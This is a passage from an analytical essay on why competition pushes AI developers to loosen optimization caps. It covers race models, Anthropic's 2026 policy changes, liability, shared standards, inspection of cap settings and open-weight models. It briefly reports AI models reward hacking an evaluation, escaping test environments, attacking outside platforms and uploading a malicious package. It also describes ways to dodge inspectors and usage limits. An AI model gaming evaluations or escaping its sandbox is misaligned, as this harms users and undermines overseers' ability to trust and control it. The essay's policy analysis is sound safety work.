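Kokotajlo sketches scenarios in which different kinds of competition decide who controls the future. If one AI project improves so fast that it gains a decisive advantage, a project that finishes 100 days later loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. If the economy gradually fills with AI agents over several decades, cost and performance matter most. In a long struggle between political factions, each faction wants the most capable advisers and cares much less about price. Kokotajlo's quick guess is that systems designed to avoid large effects on the world would do badly in the political struggle but well enough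 in the gradual economy. Capped systems would probably fare similarly, because ordinary economic work includes many jobs that people already do well, while rare and brilliant strategies matter more in the political struggle.

Kokotajlo also considers the worry that some competitor will always cut corners and win. The gains from cutting corners may be small, in which case only extremely intense competition would drive out careful designs. Too much time pressure leaves no time to make systems safe, but with too little, competition lasts long enough for small differences in cost and performance to decide the outcome.

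### When other people bear part of the loss

A developer may loosen a cap too far even without a rival, if it keeps the whole payoff while customers or bystanders bear some of the hidden loss. The figures below illustrate this incentive and do not estimate any real product. They use the same payoff and the same k of 0.2. A developer who bears a share s of the loss does best for itself by maximizing

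3 × q^(−2/3) − s × 0.2/q,

which gives q = 0.001 × s³.

| Share of loss the developer bears | q it chooses | Average payoff | Ceiling on hidden loss | Developer's worst case | Worst case for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 300 | 200 | +100 | +100 |
| Three-quarters | 0.00042 | 533 | 474 | +178 | +59 |
| Half | 0.000125 | 1,200 | 1,600 | +400 | −400 |
| One-third | 0.000037 | 2,700 | 5,400 | +900 | −2,700 |

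A developer who bears half the loss can expect at least +400, four times what it would get if it bore all of it. Other people may lose up to 800, so the worst-case total is −400. The worst-case total is negative whenever the developer bears less than two-thirds of the loss.

The effect is much weaker when scores follow a bell curve. If the average hidden loss is 0.01 standard deviations, a developer who bears all of it sets q at about 0.026, and one who bears half sets q at about 0.014. The worst-case total falls only from 1.94 to 1.84 standard deviations, because the developer gains little from a looser cap. Sharing losses is therefore mainly a problem in heavy-tailed work such as research, investment and strategy.

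### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

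Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance at

s = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if μ is at least e × n. More rivals reduce safety because each team becomes less likely to win, so the added risk counts for less in its decision, while the cut improves its chances by as much as before.

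Better information about capabilities usually raises the probability of disaster. The table gives this probability, calculated from the model's formulas, when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows the ranking, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

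Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. When teams know only their own capability, only the weaker ones take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five therefore lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When enmity and μ are both low, full information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% under full information and 78% under private information.

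The model's most useful parameter for optimization caps is μ. When μ is high, skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. A developer is in this situation when its cap reduces performance only slightly, and such a cap can survive a race. Caps that reduce performance more are under pressure that grows with the number of rivals. The harmful information in the model is about capability, so the result does not imply that developers should keep their safety settings secret. The model also leaves out customers, repeated contests and agreements between teams.

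*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion using a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If safety reduces performance only a little, developers keep safety high even when they are evenly matched. If it reduces performance a lot, the more likely case according to the paper, a subsidy that brings rivals closer together encourages both to cut corners on safety.

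There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants based their choices on their opponent's earlier choices and their own position in the race. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with lawyers, regulators and long-term customers, but it suggests that developers may be less cautious when they are behind.

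Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of racing. Each of N labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It counts only 1/N of the danger its speed creates, because a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' stakes, and it gains a better chance at a commercial prize by arriving earlier. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

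N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three labs and Gan's other values, this comes to 8.3% a month. Labs acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of r, or 0.25%.

| Arrangement for three labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
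|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |
| One lab follows the common rule alone | 35% at its rivals | 57% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan takes from a published scenario, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. If racing carries a risk of only 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 points instead of 69. In the main version, a lab that slows down alone achieves 27% of what a common rule would. The model is about speed and has no optimization caps, but its incentives resemble those of the shared-loss example, with the addition of the contest for the prize.

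### What Anthropic did in 2026

The best recent evidence on how developers respond to competitive pressure comes from broader safety limits on training and release, not from quantile settings. Those limits also differ from the KL penalty, because the teams that dropped the penalty mostly saw little danger in doing so.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions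 to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Some of Anthropic's promises in its new policy depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, delaying its model if necessary. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. To keep each promise, Anthropic needs to know about other companies' models or safeguards, and it admits in the policy that it will often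 lack this information.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the first version of the policy had a competitor clause. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Both versions started from strong future protections that Anthropic could weaken. The 2026 version starts from weaker ones and adds to them if other developers do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all the protections it already had in place.

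Williams and Freund describe a perverse incentive in Anthropic's old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very burdensome protections or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A developer has the same incentive not to find a higher k if measuring one would tighten its cap.

Williams and Freund concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep, though they worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

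Then, in November 2026, Anthropic slowed down without having made a binding promise. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is about half of it.

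Anthropic made other sacrifices too. It moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

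Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. A single day's trading can have many causes, but the rise counts against the view that markets always penalize restraint.

The two episodes can be reconciled. In February Anthropic refused to bind itself in advance, and in November it chose a limited delay that it could end at any time. A developer may likewise run a tight cap for months while refusing to promise to keep it. The delay also did not affect products already on sale, whereas a tight cap on a product would affect every customer every day. The delay is therefore weak evidence that developers would accept a lasting loss of performance.

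### Commercial reasons to curb loopholes

Developers also have selfish reasons to limit reward hacking. A customer who pays for working code and gets a fake test has to find the fault and redo the work, and may take the next job elsewhere. Sakana AI had to publicly correct its published results after an outsider found that its system had exploited the evaluation. Gangwar lists more serious embarrassments, including AI models that broke out of their test environments and attacked outside platforms, and a Claude model that uploaded a malicious package to the public Python library.

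In terms of the shared-loss example, unhappy customers raise the share of the loss that the developer bears. On those figures, the developer would have to bear at least two-thirds of the loss before the worst-case total stopped being negative. That may well happen with failures that customers notice quickly and can trace, such as broken software. It is much less likely when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, appears years later, or looks like bad luck.

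Commercial pressure also encourages developers to reduce complaints by fixing their graders, penalizing known exploits and training on cleaner data, since these remedies can preserve most of the performance. Developers have less reason to use a tight general cap, which mainly protects against rare loopholes that nobody has complained about yet.

Reducing the visible failures can even encourage a looser cap. If better training halves k in the heavy-tailed example, from 0.2 to 0.1, the best q falls to an eighth of its previous value. The net result rises from 100 to 400, but the ceiling on hidden loss also rises, from 200 to 800. Gan finds a milder version of this effect in the race model. When safety research becomes more productive, racing labs speed up, which cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

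### Liability

If the developer had to pay for all the harm its system caused, the shared-loss problem would disappear, and the developer would choose q = 0.001 on its own. To hold the developer liable, a court would need to observe the harm and trace it to the system. If liability depended on fault, the court would also need records of the setting in use.

Even with good records, a company may be unable to pay for all the damage it causes. In the example, the loophole does two million units of damage. A company with assets of one million can pay for half of that, so it has the same incentive as a developer who bears half the loss, and it would choose q = 0.000125. Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer can see q and charge more for a looser cap.

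The other difficulty is proving that the looser setting caused a particular accident. Going from q = 0.001 to q = 0.000125 makes the loophole eight times as likely, so there is a seven-in-eight chance that a given accident would not have happened under the tighter cap. If the cap is loosened by only 10%, that chance is about one in ten. A court that asked whether the change more likely than not caused the accident would find against the developer only if the cap had become more than twice as loose. The developer would therefore avoid liability for small steps, which are what the commenter on Gillen's post worried about. Strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was at fault, avoids this comparison.

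Labs also still compete for the prize under liability. In Gan's model, making each lab account for all the danger it adds therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 33%, compared with 6% under a common rule.

### Shared standards

A standard that binds every competitor addresses competitive pressure more directly. In the contest between two quantilizers, if only one firm tightens from q = 0.001 to q = 0.01, it wins 5% of the time. If both tighten, each still wins half the time, and the ceiling on hidden loss falls tenfold for both. Buyers still lose some performance, which matters little for tasks whose outcomes follow a bell curve but a great deal for tasks with heavy-tailed outcomes.

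Such a standard works only if each firm can confirm that the others comply, because a firm that secretly loosened its cap would win nearly every contest. The standard must also cover everything that can substitute for the limited setting. In Gan's model, if a rule makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety but leaves the rest free, racing labs raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. A rule that fixed q but left firms free to choose the base model and the number of calls would have a similar gap.

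An existing agreement could provide a forum. In late September 2026, the US president, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside evaluator and have a board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit speed. Joint standards may also raise antitrust concerns, though US guidance judges qualifying standards work case by case. Gan's model supports treating safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output.

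### Outside checks of the settings

An inspector could verify q with few samples. Suppose a company states that it runs a quantilizer at q = 0.1 but really uses 0.05. The inspector needs the base model and the score, and draws enough base outputs for each of 20 prompts to see where the top 5% begins. The company's system would land in that top 5% on all 20 prompts. A system that really used 0.1 would land there half the time on each prompt, and on all 20 in only about one in a million tests. The check fails where many outputs have the same score, as on pass-or-fail tasks.

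A measure of divergence could cover other kinds of cap. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the KL divergence from the original distribution to measure how much optimization a system has undergone. An inspector would have to measure it from the original model, because resetting the reference model hides earlier drift. Even an accurate figure would not rule out the possibility that a rare loophole had become far more likely.

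The inspector must also see the system that customers use. A company could tighten the cap for the test and loosen it afterwards, so the samples should come from live traffic or from logs that the company cannot edit. Ortutay reports that Amodei's November essay proposes something close to this level of access, with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside AI companies who have "employee-like access".

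Current arrangements are weaker. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the outcomes were safe. Williams and Freund note that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review of its risk reports is required only under narrow conditions.

### Limits across all of a user's calls

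An inspector can confirm that each call runs at q = 0.1 and still miss how users select among the results. Selection multiplies across calls, so a lasting cap also needs a limit on the user's whole search. With a budget of ten bits per job, for example, a user could choose among 1,024 plain draws or the results of about 102 calls at q = 0.1. The company that runs the model is best placed to enforce this limit.

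The provider would need to know who the user is, which calls belong to the same job and whether the user is choosing among the results. Someone who asks 100 unrelated questions has not loosened the cap on any of them, so a simple limit on calls would restrict ordinary customers. Repeated or slightly reworded prompts are a clue, as are requests that include earlier answers with their scores. But a user who chooses among the results on another computer reveals little, and one who divides a job among five accounts or five providers raises the cap fivefold.

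Providers could make the limit more acceptable by running the search themselves. They would see every candidate and every score, and could allow a much larger budget where a wrong answer does no harm, as with a mathematical construction that a program can check. But they would also see much more of their customers' work, which some customers would refuse. And because providers earn money from calls, one that restricts heavy users loses revenue to any competitor that does not, so the limit would probably need a shared standard.

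### Models that anyone can download

All these measures are harder to apply to a model that people download and run themselves. A quantile setting is part of the program that draws the samples, so a user can delete it. A KL penalty leaves its effect in the model's weights, but further training can remove it. The original developer cannot monitor or log the model's use, and cannot recall the copies if someone later discovers a loophole.

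An inspector can examine such a model before its release but not how people use it afterwards. It is sensible to assume that some users will search as hard as their budgets allow, so the tests before release should also include heavy search. These tests could still miss rare loopholes, because ruling out one that appears once in ten million draws would take about 30 million draws, and the developer would have to recognize it if it appeared. Liability could still fall on whoever runs the model, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

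Openness might ease the race between developers, even as it removes their control over users. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, each would take into account all the danger its research added, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real releases fall well short of this because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. A developer could also publish its findings without releasing the model's weights, and keep the model, with its cap, on its own servers.
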